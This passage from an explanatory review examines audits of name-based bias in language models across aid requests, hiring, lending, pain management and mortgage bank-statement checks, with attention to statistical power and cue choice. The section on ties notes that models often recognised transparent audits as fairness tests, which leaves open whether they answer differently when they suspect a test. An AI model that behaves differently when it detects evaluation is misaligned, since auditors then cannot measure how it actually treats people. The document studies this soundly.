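These averages ignore direction, so a model that favours white-coded names by $121 counts the same as one that favours Black-coded names by $121. The averages therefore can't show which group would gain. Ignoring direction also means that chance can only add to the average gap, much as it widened the spread of six scores in the first draft by Morla and colleagues.

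Suppose ethnicity has no influence at all, but the amounts still vary for other reasons, with a standard deviation of $500 after the balancing of stories. Each model saw 120 disguised lists of this kind. The difference between two groups' averages then has a standard error of

500 × √(2/120) ≈ $65

and its average size, ignoring direction, is about $51. In the transparent lists, equal splitting removes nearly all such variation. Some of the increase from $36 to $121 may therefore be chance, and Lukk doesn't report how much to expect from chance alone.

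A model may split the aid equally because it detects a fairness test, because it learned from similar tests during training, or because equal shares are the right answer when four people have the same need.

### Why the person needs help

Models responded much more strongly to the cause of need. When five versions of one story were shown side by side under names from the same group, applicants with an outside cause received $469 more on average than those whose own choice had led to the problem. Applicants whose own choice had led to the problem received $691 more than those with a stigmatised cause. Applicants with a stigmatised problem received $795 more if they were taking steps to fix it, although Grok 4.20 raises that average with a difference of $3,508. The average for the other thirteen models is about $586.

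In the rankings, each of these contrasts moved a request by more than one position out of five, which was at least sixteen times the penalty for Asian-coded names.

The dollar comparison is less one-sided when the stories differ. In a subset of disguised lists, the median model gave only $165 more for an outside cause than for the applicant's own choice, and $100 more for a remedy. Those amounts are close to the $121 gap by ethnicity, which includes some chance variation. They rose to $381 and $467 when the prompt told models to consider who was "most deserving of support". Adding such a phrase may change who gets a charity's money far more than switching names would, and the charity may not want a model to penalise people for a drinking problem.

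### The retest in hiring, lending and triage

Vohra and Ravikiran put Lukk's 40 names on the job, loan and emergency profiles written by Morla and colleagues. Each field had 12 profiles, which made 480 combinations of profile and name per field. Five newer models judged them: two open models, Qwen3.5-397B and Kimi K3, along with Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra. Each model rated single applications from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions about them, and ranked groups of four with ties allowed. The researchers sent 40,726 requests, including follow-up tests.

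The 36 comparisons planned in advance were of Black-, Hispanic- and Asian-coded names with white-coded ones, and of women with men, in each of the three fields and three question formats. None of the 36 differences remained significant after correction for multiple testing. The main test compared the effect of Black-coded names in hiring between rating and ranking, and detected no difference.

The ratings lean the same way as before. Black-coded names scored 0.047 points higher than white-coded ones in hiring and 0.045 higher in lending, about half the advantage in the aid requests. In triage the difference was only 0.003. The lending result would be significant on its own, since chance would produce a difference that large about once in 400 tries. With 36 comparisons, though, a single result must be rarer than about one in 700 to pass the correction. The lending result does not pass, but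 a small rating advantage remains possible.

Names had less scope to affect yes-or-no decisions. In hiring, the models shortlisted 56 percent of applications, and the callback gap was 0.2 percentage points in favour of white-coded names, with an interval that included zero. When the models submitted decisions through function calls, the structured commands that agents use to operate other software, the gap was 1.5 points in favour of Black-coded names, again indistinguishable from zero.

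Two of the models repeated the hiring ratings with step-by-step reasoning switched on. The average advantage they gave Black-coded names fell from 0.075 points to 0.009. The test was too small to be conclusive, but it gave no sign that reasoning would have revealed a hidden bias.

### When a null result excludes an effect

An experiment can find no effect because none exists or because the experiment is too small to detect one. Vohra and Ravikiran used two checks to tell these cases apart.

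The simpler check was to add artificial disparities of known size, in standard deviations, to the triage rankings and measure how much of each the analysis recovered.

| Planted | Recovered | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.12 to 0.17 |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.07 to 0.22 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 to 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 to 0.62 |

The analysis reliably detects the two larger planted disparities. But a penalty of 0.067 positions is only about 0.06 standard deviations, and at that size the intervals include zero. The planted disparities therefore show that the method works, but not that it could have detected the disputed effect.

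An equivalence test addresses that problem. The researcher first names the smallest effect worth excluding, called the margin. The test then asks whether the data rule out every effect that large or larger, in either direction. In practice, the 90 percent confidence interval has to fit entirely inside the margin:

−margin < estimate ± 1.645 × standard error < margin

The researchers took their margins from the aid experiment, 0.090 points for ratings and 0.067 positions for rankings. The hiring ratings fell narrowly within the margin, with an interval of 0.009 to 0.084 points in favour of Black-coded names, so the data exclude an advantage of 0.090 but not one of 0.08. The lending and triage ratings also exclude an effect of the published size.

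The first 150 hiring lists per model gave too imprecise a result, so the researchers added 600 more per model, and they disclose that they did this after seeing that result. With all 750 lists per model, the estimate was 0.008 positions in favour of Black-coded names, with a standard error of 0.027. The 90 percent interval runs from 0.036 positions in favour of white-coded names to 0.052 in favour of Black-coded names, which is inside the margin.

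They did not extend the lending and triage rankings, and those samples could not have passed whatever the estimate.

| Ranking test | Standard error | Distance from the estimate to each end of the 90% interval | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring, extended | 0.027 | 0.044 | 0.067 |
| Lending | 0.047 | 0.077 | 0.067 |
| Triage | 0.083 | 0.137 | 0.067 |

Even if the lending estimate had been exactly zero, its interval would have extended 0.077 positions in each direction. For rankings, the retest therefore rules out a penalty of the published size in hiring, but neither confirms nor rules out one in lending and triage.

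The hiring result is also limited because its equivalence test compares Black-coded with white-coded names, while its margin of 0.067 is the penalty that Lukk found for Asian-coded names. In the aid experiment, Black-coded names had no ranking penalty. The retest found no significant penalty for Asian-coded names either, but it gives no equivalence bound for them. An equivalence test on Asian-coded names would check the original reversal more directly.

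### Ties, recognition and the order of the list

The retest also helps interpret the equal splits. In two of its four kinds of ranking list, all the names belonged to a single ethnic group and sex. The researchers showed a model one of the requests it had received earlier and asked what the request had been for, first as a multiple-choice question and later as an open question. The last two columns give the share of answers that called the request a test of fairness or bias.

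| Contents of the list | Lists with ties | Multiple choice | Own words |
|---|---|---|---|
| One application under names from four ethnic groups | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| One application under names from one group, with a different hobby or neighbourhood | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Different applications, names from four ethnic groups | 0% | 70% | 2% |
| Different applications, names from one group | 0% | 74% | 5% |

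The models tied applicants who differed only in a hobby just as consistently as applicants who differed only in ethnicity. The instructions allowed ties, and the models gave them whenever the applications were otherwise the same, so the ties were not a special precaution about race. This makes the innocent explanation of Lukk's equal splits more plausible. But the lists with identical applications were also the ones the models took for tests, so the experiment can't separate the effect of identical applications from the effect of suspecting a test.

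The multiple-choice question overstates how often models recognise an audit, because it offers "a test of fairness or demographic bias" as an answer. Models chose that answer for 74 percent of lists that contained no ethnic comparison. When they answered in their own words, they almost never described the disguised lists as fairness tests. Disguising an audit therefore seems to hide its purpose well. The results of a transparent audit mostly show that a model can recognise identical applications.

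Being listed first improved an applicant's rank by 0.11 positions (interval 0.03 to 0.18), or 0.094 standard deviations. The largest demographic effect in the rankings was 0.049 standard deviations. Vohra and Ravikiran conclude that verdicts depend more on how researchers build an audit than on demographic bias. Their data don't fully support the comparison, because the difference between the two effects could be due to chance.

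An auditor can cancel the effect of order by rotating the names through every position, but an employer that submits each list once can't. If the employer sorts applicants alphabetically, those with surnames early in the alphabet will tend to benefit, and such surnames are more common in some ethnic groups than in others.

Rewording the instructions seemed at first to matter even more. Under one new wording, Black-coded names scored 0.32 points lower than white-coded ones. The researchers then found that their schedule had paired Black-coded names with weaker applications in that part of the experiment. When they compared scores for the same applications, the effect of the wording shrank to 0.01 points. This mistake is easy to make with a subsample, and an auditor can catch it by checking that every name appears equally often on every application.

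### Choices between two people

In many real decisions, people compete for one place, and a model that has to choose between them can't treat them as equal. Rozado (2026), in *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, had 20 models choose between two people in 24 situations. The Manhattan Institute, a conservative US think tank, published the report. In half of the situations the person chosen gained something, such as a mortgage, a promotion or an organ transplant, and in the other half they faced a loss, such as a layoff or an eviction. The two people had different documents, but each pair appeared twice with the identities swapped, so both groups being compared had the same documents overall.

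With names as the only cue, the models chose women for 54.1 percent of the benefits, 8.2 percentage points more than men. Stating each person's sex explicitly raised the women's share to 56.4 percent. When sex was stated and the choice was harmful, the models chose men slightly more often, at 51.3 percent.

Ethnicity had less effect. When the documents stated it, white candidates won benefits very slightly less often than the others. With names alone, the groups did about equally well. This is some evidence against the idea that forced choices generally penalise minority-coded names, but it isn't decisive, because a penalty of 0.067 positions among four people corresponds to a split of only about 52 to 48 between two.

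Order again mattered at least as much as identity. When models chose between a man and a woman for a benefit, they picked the person listed first 57.2 percent of the time. Rozado recommends running each comparison several times in random order and averaging the results. That would remove the advantage of being listed first but leave any consistent preference for one sex.

A second experiment shows more directly that comparing people can enlarge a preference. In *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, Rozado (2026) had 22 models choose between a woman's and a man's résumé for 70 professions, and they picked the woman 56.9 percent of the time. When the same models scored the résumés one at a time from 1 to 10, they still favored women, but only negligibly.

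Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *To Compare, or Not to Compare*, found the same pattern in short scenarios built to test for stereotypes. A model might have to decide whether a school should hire Mary as a maths teacher, or choose between Mary and James for the job. Across several such tests, open models showed stronger preferences when they had to compare people. In a test about who should receive an advantage, Llama 3.1 70B treated men and women almost equally when it considered them one at a time, but favoured women by 77 percentage points in direct comparisons. When the prompt contained enough information to determine the answer, the difference between the two formats was no longer significant.

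Letting a model decline doesn't necessarily remove the preference. Marcuzzi and colleagues added the option "Prefer not to answer" and described its effect on the remaining choices as marginal, but in the test about who should receive an advantage, the effect was sometimes large. Llama 3.1 70B declined 92 percent of the time, and the gap between the sexes in its other answers fell from 77 points to 33. A rule that permits ties can therefore change a result, at least where nothing else separates the candidates.

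### Does the question explain the conflicting studies?

Lukk argues that the form of the question can explain why earlier researchers found bias in opposite directions, and it probably is part of the explanation. Comparisons can reveal a preference that single judgements barely show, and different kinds of output can give different impressions of the same model's bias. Keita and colleagues, for instance, found higher salary estimates for male versions of a résumé, only a small tilt towards managerial jobs, and warmer adjectives for female versions.

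But the difference between single judgements and comparisons can't explain most of the conflict. Lukk lists eight earlier audits, six of which showed the model one person at a time. Two of those six found that models favoured women and minorities, and the other four found the opposite.

The other possible explanation is that the reversal is specific to the aid requests, or to rankings that forbid ties. Vohra and Ravikiran reran the original aid materials on their five models. The penalty for Asian-coded names in rankings was 0.064 positions, almost the same as the published figure, and the rating advantage for Black-coded names was 0.193 points, about twice the published one. Both effects were in the same direction as the originals, which suggests that the materials produce them. But both intervals included zero, so the rerun neither confirms the original effects nor shows that they would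 disappear with newer models.

The ban on ties is a weaker explanation. If it caused the penalty, the penalty should be largest in lists of identical requests, where models would most often call a tie if allowed. It was smaller there, at 0.050 positions, than in the disguised lists, at 0.075. Models almost never called ties in the disguised lists in either experiment, even in the retest, which allowed them.

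A more likely cause is how closely matched the applicants were. In the retest, each disguised list contained applications of four different levels of quality, so quality could determine most of the ranking and leave little room for names to affect it. The aid requests in a disguised list had different stories but the same kind of cause, and Lukk designed the stories to be roughly interchangeable. Marcuzzi and colleagues also found that comparisons mattered most when the prompt didn't determine the answer. None of these experiments tested the explanation directly. That would take disguised lists of equally strong job applicants, with enough of them to detect a penalty of 0.067 positions for each group.

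## Names compared with other signals of identity

Most experiments so far use a name to stand for an ethnic group, but a name can also suggest social class, country of birth or age. Morla and colleagues asked ten volunteers what they inferred from the 30 names used in the team's tests of hiring, lending and triage. The volunteers recognised the intended ethnic group every time. They also judged Black-coded names to be lower in socioeconomic status in 56 percent of ratings, and never judged white-coded names that way. If a model treats DeShawn Jackson differently from Matthew Sullivan, the experiment can't show whether the model responded to race, class or both.

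### What people read into a name

Each volunteer rated every name without seeing an application. Each ethnic group had ten names and received 100 ratings. The volunteers thought the person was born abroad in 95 percent of ratings for Hispanic-coded names and in none for white- or Black-coded names. Black-coded names were also less familiar to them, with an average score of 3.01 against 3.95 for both white- and Hispanic-coded names. The researchers recruited the volunteers themselves, so the exact percentages may not hold for the general public, but the differences between groups are large.

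To separate race from class, an experiment would need Black- and white-coded names that people associate with the same social class. Lukk came closer to this by choosing names with similar ratings for competence. Hispanic-coded names also suggest foreign birth, so Morla and colleagues don't treat any result for these names as an effect of race.

An applicant named Lakisha Washington misses the interview whether the model reacted to her race or to a guess about her income. Because people associate Black-coded names with low status so much more often, a penalty for low status would also fall mostly on Black applicants. But a penalty for class would also affect white applicants whose names suggest a poor background, while a penalty for race would also affect a Black applicant named Matthew Sullivan if another detail on his résumé revealed his race.

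Names also differ in how easy they are to read and say. Morla and colleagues found slightly lower hiring scores for white-male-coded names, and difficulty of pronunciation could explain part of this result. Volunteers rated these names 4.54 for ease of pronunciation, against an average of 4.78 for the other groups, although the researchers had expected them to be easy. The hardest name was Geoffrey Schroeder. When the researchers removed everyone called Schroeder, the direction held in three of their four significant results and the effect grew in two, which is weak evidence against this explanation.

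Models may differ in what they associate with a name. When the researchers put similar questions to four models, all four recognised the intended ethnic group every time. One rated 93 percent of the Black-coded names as lower in status, while a Qwen model rated none of them that way.

### Stated race and names in pain treatment

Comparing a name with an explicit statement of race can show what the name contributes. Developers train models to be careful with protected characteristics, so a model might answer cautiously about "a Black woman" and less cautiously about Lakisha Washington. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, from November 2026, tested this idea in pain management, where disparities in human care are well documented. In the United States, patients from racial minorities receive less pain treatment than white patients.

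The first part of the study gave four small open models six short medical cases, such as a kidney stone or a broken thigh bone. Each case was repeated with male and female patients from four ethnic groups. One version stated the patient's race and sex, and the other gave only a name, with two names for each combination of race and sex. Each model rated the patient's pain from 0 to 10 and chose a type of painkiller.

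The second part added 50 cases written by a clinician and extended the test to 17 models, including GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Some models ran at several settings, for example with and without step-by-step reasoning, for a total of 24 configurations and 58,080 answers.

The researchers compared each group with white men on the same case. None of the 1,386 comparisons in the second part remained significant after correction across the whole study. The table covers the 17 configurations that answered the clinician's cases. The first three rows compare the pain ratings of Black and white patients, and the last row covers all groups and outcomes.

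| | Race stated | Name only |
|---|---|---|
| Configurations with higher ratings for Black patients | 15 | 12 |
| Median difference, in points | 0.03 higher for Black patients | 0.02 higher for Black patients |
| Largest difference favouring Black patients, in points | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Differences significant within one configuration | 6 | 0 |

All six significant differences favoured Black patients, who received higher pain ratings or more frequent offers of an opioid. This is only thin evidence that models respond more to the word "Black" than to a name. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, with reasoning off, rated Black men's pain 0.147 points higher than white men's when the case stated race and 0.140 points higher when it gave only a name. Only the first difference was significant after the correction, although the two are almost the same size.

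The results also show why an audit needs several names per group. In the first part of the study, Google's Gemma 3 12B seemed to rate every other group's pain slightly higher than white men's. The study used two white male names, and nearly all of the difference came from one of them. The other groups scored 0.133 points higher than Greg Baker but only 0.010 higher than Todd Walsh. If Greg Baker had been the only white male name, the researchers might have reported a bias against white men. They did not formally test the difference between the two names, so chance could also explain it.

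The evidence on opioids is weaker than the evidence on pain ratings. With only six cases, the first part could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points in how often a group received a strong opioid. In the second part, most differences were within 10 points, but nine of the 17 configurations offered white men an opioid at least 95 percent of the time, which left little room for a difference in any group's favour. The clinician's recommended answer was a low-dose opioid in all 50 cases, so the test can't show whether models wrongly withhold opioids from some groups.

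The study was exploratory. The researchers did not preregister it, and they finalized their hypotheses after seeing the first part's results. They had expected the models to give patients with Black- and Hispanic-coded names lower pain ratings and fewer opioids, but no model in the first part showed that pattern.

A trial run had produced an even clearer null result, but this was because its cases included the patient's own pain rating, and two of the four models copied that number every time. The researchers removed the ratings from the later cases.

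### An earlier test with mortgages

Stating an applicant's race made a much larger difference in an experiment with an old model, where it hurt Black applicants. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, Bowen, Price and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, a 2023 model, the details of 1,000 real mortgage applications. They submitted each application with the applicant's race stated as Black and as white, at three credit scores. The model decided whether to approve the loan and chose an interest rate.

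Two further tests replaced the stated race with a name or a city, apparently using the same model. The city test used the cities in each state with the highest and lowest shares of Black residents. All the gaps below disadvantage Black applicants, or applicants with a Black-coded name or city.

| Signal of race | Approval rate | Interest rate |
|---|---|---|
| Race stated | 8.5 points lower | 0.35 points higher |
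| Name | 1.3 points lower | 0.10 points higher |
| City | 0.3 points lower (not significant) | 0.06 points higher |

With race stated, the approval gap was as large as the effect of a 120-point drop in credit score. With names, it was less than a sixth as large. An audit that used only names would have found the right direction but greatly understated how this model treated applicants whose race it knew. An audit that used only cities and recorded only approvals would have found nothing, although the model still charged more in the cities with more Black residents. (A city also says something about local house prices and incomes, so race may not explain all of that difference.)

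Bowen and colleagues then told the model to "use no bias". When the applicant's race was stated, this instruction removed the gap in approvals but only about 60 percent of the gap in interest rates. A lender that checked only approvals would have missed the remaining gap in rates.

In the pain study, stating the patient's race slightly favoured Black patients. The two experiments used different tasks and different models, so comparing them can't show whether the direction of bias has changed in newer models. An old result with stated race doesn't reliably predict how a current model will respond to a name.

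### How far different signals agree

An auditor who picks one cue, or signal of identity, usually assumes that another cue for the same group would lead to the same conclusion. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, tested that assumption with 14.8 million prompts. In each prompt, a user asked for advice about seeing a doctor, what salary to request or whether someone had broken the law. The right answer never depended on the user's race or sex. They used GPT-5.2 and two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B.

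The researchers signalled race in four ways: giving the user's first name, stating the user's race, putting an earlier conversation by a Black or white user before the question, or rewriting the question in African American English. For each prompt, they measured how far the cue shifted the model's answer from the one it gave without the cue. They then calculated the correlation between the shifts from different cues, separately for Black and white users. A correlation of 1 would mean that two cues shifted the answers in the same pattern.

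| Cues compared | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Names from different lists | 0.99 |
| Conversations from different collections | 0.92 |
| Names and stated race | 0.84 |
| Conversations and other cues | about 0.7 |
| Dialect and other cues | 0.49 |

The near-perfect agreement between lists of names is less reassuring than it looks, because Black- and white-coded names also shifted the answers in almost the same pattern, with a correlation of about 0.99. Most of the shift therefore came from adding a line with any name at all. The choice of cue affected the answers more than the choice of group did. Averaged over all the cues, answers for Black and white users with the same cue had a correlation of 0.98, compared with 0.66 for answers for the same group with different cues.

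The group a model favoured also depended on the cue. In eight of the nine combinations of model and task for race, and eight of the nine for sex, Tonneau and colleagues found a pair of cues that pointed in opposite directions, with confidence intervals that did not overlap. An audit with one cue would have pointed in the opposite direction from the majority of cues 32.4 percent of the time for race and 22.6 percent for sex. Names rarely went against the majority, but dialect did so in six of the nine combinations for race. These counts don't measure how large the differences were. With so many prompts, even a tiny difference can be statistically clear, and the gaps between Black- and white-coded names were mostly close to zero.

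One reason for the disagreement is that models often don't connect a first name with race. When the researchers asked for the user's race and allowed "unknown", Llama and GPT-5.2 identified Black users more than 99 percent of the time if the prompt stated their race. With first names, Llama identified them 5 to 11 percent of the time, depending on the list, and GPT-5.2 9 to 36 percent. Morla and colleagues' models recognised every name, but they were given full names such as DeShawn Jackson with no other text, which is a much stronger signal than a first name in a longer prompt.

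A cue can also change a model's answers even when the model doesn't infer race from it. OLMo never identified the writers of African American English as Black, yet its answers changed more with dialect than the other two models' answers did. It may have responded to grammar, or to how formal the question sounded. Either response could still disadvantage people who write this way, just as a penalty for low-status names would disadvantage people who have those names.

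*One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar conclusion with six cues and seven models, most of them older. The cues generally changed answers in similar ways, but the choice of cue could still change whether a model seemed biased. Explicit statements of identity produced larger differences between groups than subtler cues did.

Both studies tested the advice models give their users. In hiring or lending, the model evaluates someone other than its user, usually with more information, so the correlations may not hold. Dialect can still matter in hiring, because applicants write cover letters and answer questions in chat interviews.

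### Names, pronouns and descriptive words

Like real applications, the résumés in the salary experiment by Keita and colleagues contained several cues at once. Each résumé had twelve versions, one for each sex in six ethnic groups. The versions differed in name, titles such as Mr. or Mrs., pronouns, a line about memberships and a few descriptive phrases. One candidate was described as an "understanding" professional and "people manager" in the female version, and as a "technical" professional and "technical lead" in the male version. The five models estimated a salary in the role of either an ordinary recruiter or a senior HR expert.

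The male versions of the résumés had an advantage of 1 to 3 percent with every model in both roles. To find out how much of this came from the name, the researchers made new versions of 300 of the 2,484 résumés, both Black and white. Some combined a man's name, title and pronouns with the phrases written for women, and others did the reverse. This experiment used four models because GPT-3.5 was no longer available.

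The table shows how much each change raised the estimate, as a percentage of the average for the original female versions. An asterisk marks an effect that was not statistically significant.

| Model and role | Male name, title and pronouns | Male-coded phrases | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, recruiter | −0.41* | 1.03 | 0.62 |
| DeepSeek, recruiter | 1.47 | 1.03 | 2.50 |
| Llama, recruiter | 1.33 | 2.34 | 3.67 |
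| Mistral, recruiter | 1.19 | 2.48 | 3.67 |
| GPT-4o-mini, senior expert | −0.19* | 1.49 | 1.29 |
| DeepSeek, senior expert | 0.45* | 1.51 | 1.96 |
| Llama, senior expert | 1.99 | 1.68 | 3.67 |
| Mistral, senior expert | 0.47* | 2.85 | 3.32 |

The phrases raised the estimate in all eight cases, and the name, title and pronouns detectably raised it in four. In those four, Keita and colleagues attribute roughly a third to three-fifths of the gap to the name, title and pronouns. That range overstates the typical share because it covers only the cases with a detectable effect. Over all eight cases, the share is about 30 percent.

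For GPT-4o-mini, the whole gap came from the phrases. An employer that deleted names, titles and pronouns but kept the phrases would not have reduced it. However, the researchers chose strongly stereotyped phrases, and a recruiter might reasonably pay a technical lead more than a people manager. The experiment also can't isolate the effect of the name, because the title and pronouns changed with it.

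The instructions also affected the gap. When the researchers told the models to base the salary only on the name, while still showing them the full résumé, the difference between men and women grew in eight of the ten combinations. Because the models had been told to use the name, this result is better evidence of what they can do with a name than of what they normally do.

Differences between ethnic groups were less consistent. For the ordinary recruiter, the researchers compared every pair of groups separately for men and women, which made 30 comparisons per model. Of these, 19 were significant for GPT-3.5, 17 for GPT-4o-mini, 16 for DeepSeek, five for Mistral and none for Llama. Asian versions tended to receive the highest estimates, and white and Native American versions the lowest.

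The ranking may partly reflect how recognisable each group was. When Keita and colleagues asked four models to identify the group, the models were right at least 98.5 percent of the time for Asian, Black, Hispanic and Arab versions. They were right 48 percent of the time for Native American versions and 8 percent for white ones, and in most of the remaining cases they answered that they couldn't tell. These two groups were also at the bottom of the ranking. The comparison between white and Black versions may therefore be between a candidate of unknown background and one the model recognises as Black.

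### Does an association with status change decisions?

A model can associate a name with wealth or poverty without the name affecting its decision on an application. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) tested this by comparing ten Chilean surnames strongly associated with the country's elite with ten common ones. It also included ten rare surnames, because a model might respond to a name's rarity rather than its status.

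First, eight models divided 100 probability points among the types of university and school that a person with a given surname might have attended. Then they scored invented applications for university places, jobs, research fellowships and legal aid, each under both an elite and a common surname. The table shows the advantage of elite over common surnames in each test for four of the models.

| Model | Points for high-status schools and universities | Application score, in standard deviations |
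|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 62.1 | 0.000 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 53.6 | 0.002 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 40.8 | −0.049 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 7.0 | 0.095 |

Gemini 3.6 Flash had the strongest association but no measurable effect on its scores. Llama 4 Maverick had one of the weakest associations and the largest, though still small, effect in favour of elite surnames. For five of the eight models, including Gemini and Claude, the data rule out an effect of 0.10 standard deviations or more in either direction. Results for the other three, including GPT-5.4 Mini and Llama, were too uncertain to rule out an effect of that size.

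Across the eight models, the correlation between how strongly a model associated surnames with the elite and how much those surnames affected its application scores was 0.201. The estimate is imprecise because there are so few models, and its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −0.6 to 0.8. A correlation is also hard to detect when nearly all the effects are close to zero. The results for individual models are better evidence. Gemini and Claude associated surnames with the elite but did not score applications with those surnames any higher.

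Qwen 3.7 Max instead scored applications with a surname lower than the same applications without one, by 2.7 points for elite surnames, 3.3 for common ones and 5.8 for rare ones. Researchers who compared a rare surname with no name could mistake this general penalty for one against a particular group.

The applications in this study contained clear evidence of merit, so a model had little reason to rely on a surname. Abdullah X had also planned repeat runs and an English version, but cancelled them when the project's spending reached $7.10, above its preset limit of $6.75. The study therefore leaves open whether the associations would influence decisions with other prompts or with applications that contain less evidence of merit.

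### What a null result from names leaves untested

If changing the name doesn't change the model's output, the model may not have associated the name with the intended ethnicity. If it makes that association for few of the names, the audit has barely tested its response to ethnicity.

A model that recognises the names may still respond to a clearer or different cue. GPT-4 Turbo reacted far more strongly to stated race than to names. Keita and colleagues also cite an experiment in which text in African American English led models to suggest less prestigious jobs. Testing with names alone would not have detected this effect, and removing names from applications wouldn't prevent it.

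A name test also can't detect disparate impact. The pain study cites a test of emergency triage in which a history of homelessness, psychiatric illness or drug use had a harmful effect on a patient's priority, but race, language and insurance did not. Such a model could do more harm to an ethnic group in which more patients have been homeless, whatever their names.

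## Names that suggest foreign origin or religion

Morla and colleagues' volunteers usually took a Hispanic-coded name as a sign that the person was born abroad. A mortgage lender may similarly ask a language model to judge whether money came from abroad. In *MortarBench*, Toles, Lu and colleagues (2026) gave seven models a bank statement and asked which deposits could have come from abroad. The models picked deposits from people with English names in 15.7 percent of cases and from people with non-English names in 74.0 percent. The second figure includes names in Arabic, Hindi and Chinese script, which rarely appear on a US bank statement. It falls to about 50 percent when all the names are in Latin letters.

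### The deposit test

Before a lender approves a mortgage, a loan officer checks the application against the borrower's bank statements. Some firms now give the officer a chatbot that answers questions about these documents. Toles and colleagues at Columbia University and the company Tidalwave collected real questions from one such chatbot and built artificial 60-day statements that matched the patterns in 300 real ones. Even the best models gave exactly the right answer in only about 78 percent of cases.

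To test the effect of names, the researchers added a line to a bank statement that read "ACH CREDIT" followed by the sender's name. ACH, the Automated Clearing House, is the ordinary US network for salaries and transfers between banks. The researchers combined common first names and surnames into ten names for each of six languages. The Arabic, Hindi and Chinese names appeared once in their own script and once in Latin letters. The table shows the percentage of deposits that each model listed as possibly foreign.

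| Model | English | Spanish and French | Arabic, Hindi and Chinese, Latin letters | Arabic, Hindi and Chinese, own script |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40 | 95 | 100 | 100 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 20 | 75 | 83 | 100 |
| Qwen3 32B | 30 | 65 | 57 | 100 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0 | 35 | 57 | 100 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 20 | 40 | 50 | 77 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 | 15 | 23 | 100 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 70 |

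Five models flagged every name written in its own script. The article's text lists only four of them, but its full results add Qwen3 32B. This column mixes the effect of the name with the effect of the script, because foreign letters on a US statement could themselves suggest a foreign bank. The columns with Latin letters are a better test of the names.

The models differ so much on non-English names that an average doesn't describe any of them well. GPT-5.5 flagged none of the 50 names, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 49. Claude also flagged four of the ten English names, so it seems prone to flagging deposits from individuals in general. The models flagged Chinese names in Latin letters most often, at 77 percent on average, compared with 43 percent for Arabic names and 39 percent for Hindi ones.

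Each model answered once per name, so a single name shifts the rate for its language by 10 percentage points. DeepSeek flagged three of ten French names and no English ones, a difference that would arise by chance about one time in five. A difference of ten to none would arise by chance about once in 90,000 times. The researchers did not repeat identical prompts in this test, so it is unknown how much the answers vary when the prompt stays the same, but random variation can't explain the largest gaps.

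Toles and colleagues also tested company names, translating ten invented ones into the same languages. When everything was written in Latin letters, the models flagged 19 percent of the English company names and 70 percent of the others. GPT-5.5, which had flagged no personal names in Latin letters, flagged six of the ten Spanish company names. A model could therefore flag a borrower's salary every payday if they work for a local business with a Spanish name.

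### What a flag could cost an applicant

An applicant's name is no evidence of how well they would do a job, so a recruiter has no good reason to use it. But the loan officer is asking a factual question, where the money came from, and the sender's name may be slight evidence of the answer. People with family abroad probably receive more money from abroad than others do.

However, the small amount of information in a name does not justify so many flags. If 5 in every 100 deposits from people with non-English names came from abroad, a model that flagged 50 of the 100, including all 5 foreign ones, would be wrong about 45. The test question was also which deposits "could be" foreign, and the added line gave no country. On that evidence, any of the senders could have been abroad, so a consistent reader would flag all of these deposits or none.

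A flag would probably lead the officer to ask for proof of who sent the money and why. The applicant might then need a letter from a relative or papers from another bank while the seller waits or an offered interest rate expires. The chance of a flag grows with each deposit. DeepSeek flagged 48 percent of the non-English names in Latin letters. If three relatives with such names each send money, and the flags are independent, the chance of at least one flag is 86 percent (1 − 0.52³). An audit that compared only final approvals would miss this burden, because a flag doesn't itself reject the loan.

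The test changed the names of the people sending money, not the applicant's name, so deleting the applicant's name would not help. A lender can't simply delete the senders' names as well, because officers need them for other checks, such as whether salary payments come from the employer named on the application.

### Keeping only the certain answers

The models tended to list too many transactions in general. Gemini 3.1 Pro included at least one incorrect transaction in 37 percent of the questions that asked for a list, and never left out a correct one. Toles and colleagues therefore changed the procedure so that the model lists every transaction that might be relevant, states its assumptions about each, and rates its confidence from 1 to 5. A program then keeps only the transactions rated 5.

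This reduced the average gap between English and non-English personal names from 58 to 33 points. Almost all of the remaining gap came from non-English names written in their original script. After the change, the models flagged 2 percent of non-English personal names written in Latin letters and none of the English ones. The change was less effective for company names, where the models still flagged 29 percent of non-English names in Latin letters.

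The confidence threshold may not explain all of the improvement, because the new prompt also told models to think out loud, while the original told them not to. Under the stricter procedure, six of the seven models missed a relevant transaction more often on the main set of questions. For GPT-5.5, the share of list questions with a missed transaction rose from 1.3 to 7.7 percent. The name test doesn't measure whether the models would still catch deposits that actually come from abroad.

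### Informal money transfers

Many migrant workers send money through informal networks such as hawala, in which brokers in two places settle payments between themselves without a bank transfer. Toles and colleagues tested whether models treat these networks differently. They chose questions unrelated to foreign money and added a transaction through a US service such as Venmo, a mainly non-US service such as Alipay, or an informal network. They counted how often the model included that transaction in its answer.

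US and non-US services fared almost the same, with an average difference of 2.8 points. The differences were larger for the informal networks. Gemini included them 23 points more often than non-US services and GPT-5.5 18 points more often, while Claude included them 7 points less often.

These differences rest on very few answers. The published rates imply that Gemini included 15 of 28 informal transfers and 17 of 56 transfers through non-US services. That difference is of borderline statistical significance, even before accounting for repeated questions. Claude's difference comes from four transactions. The word "hawala" also describes how the money moved, so a model might have a better reason to react to it than to a personal name.

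### Arab, Turkish and Moroccan names

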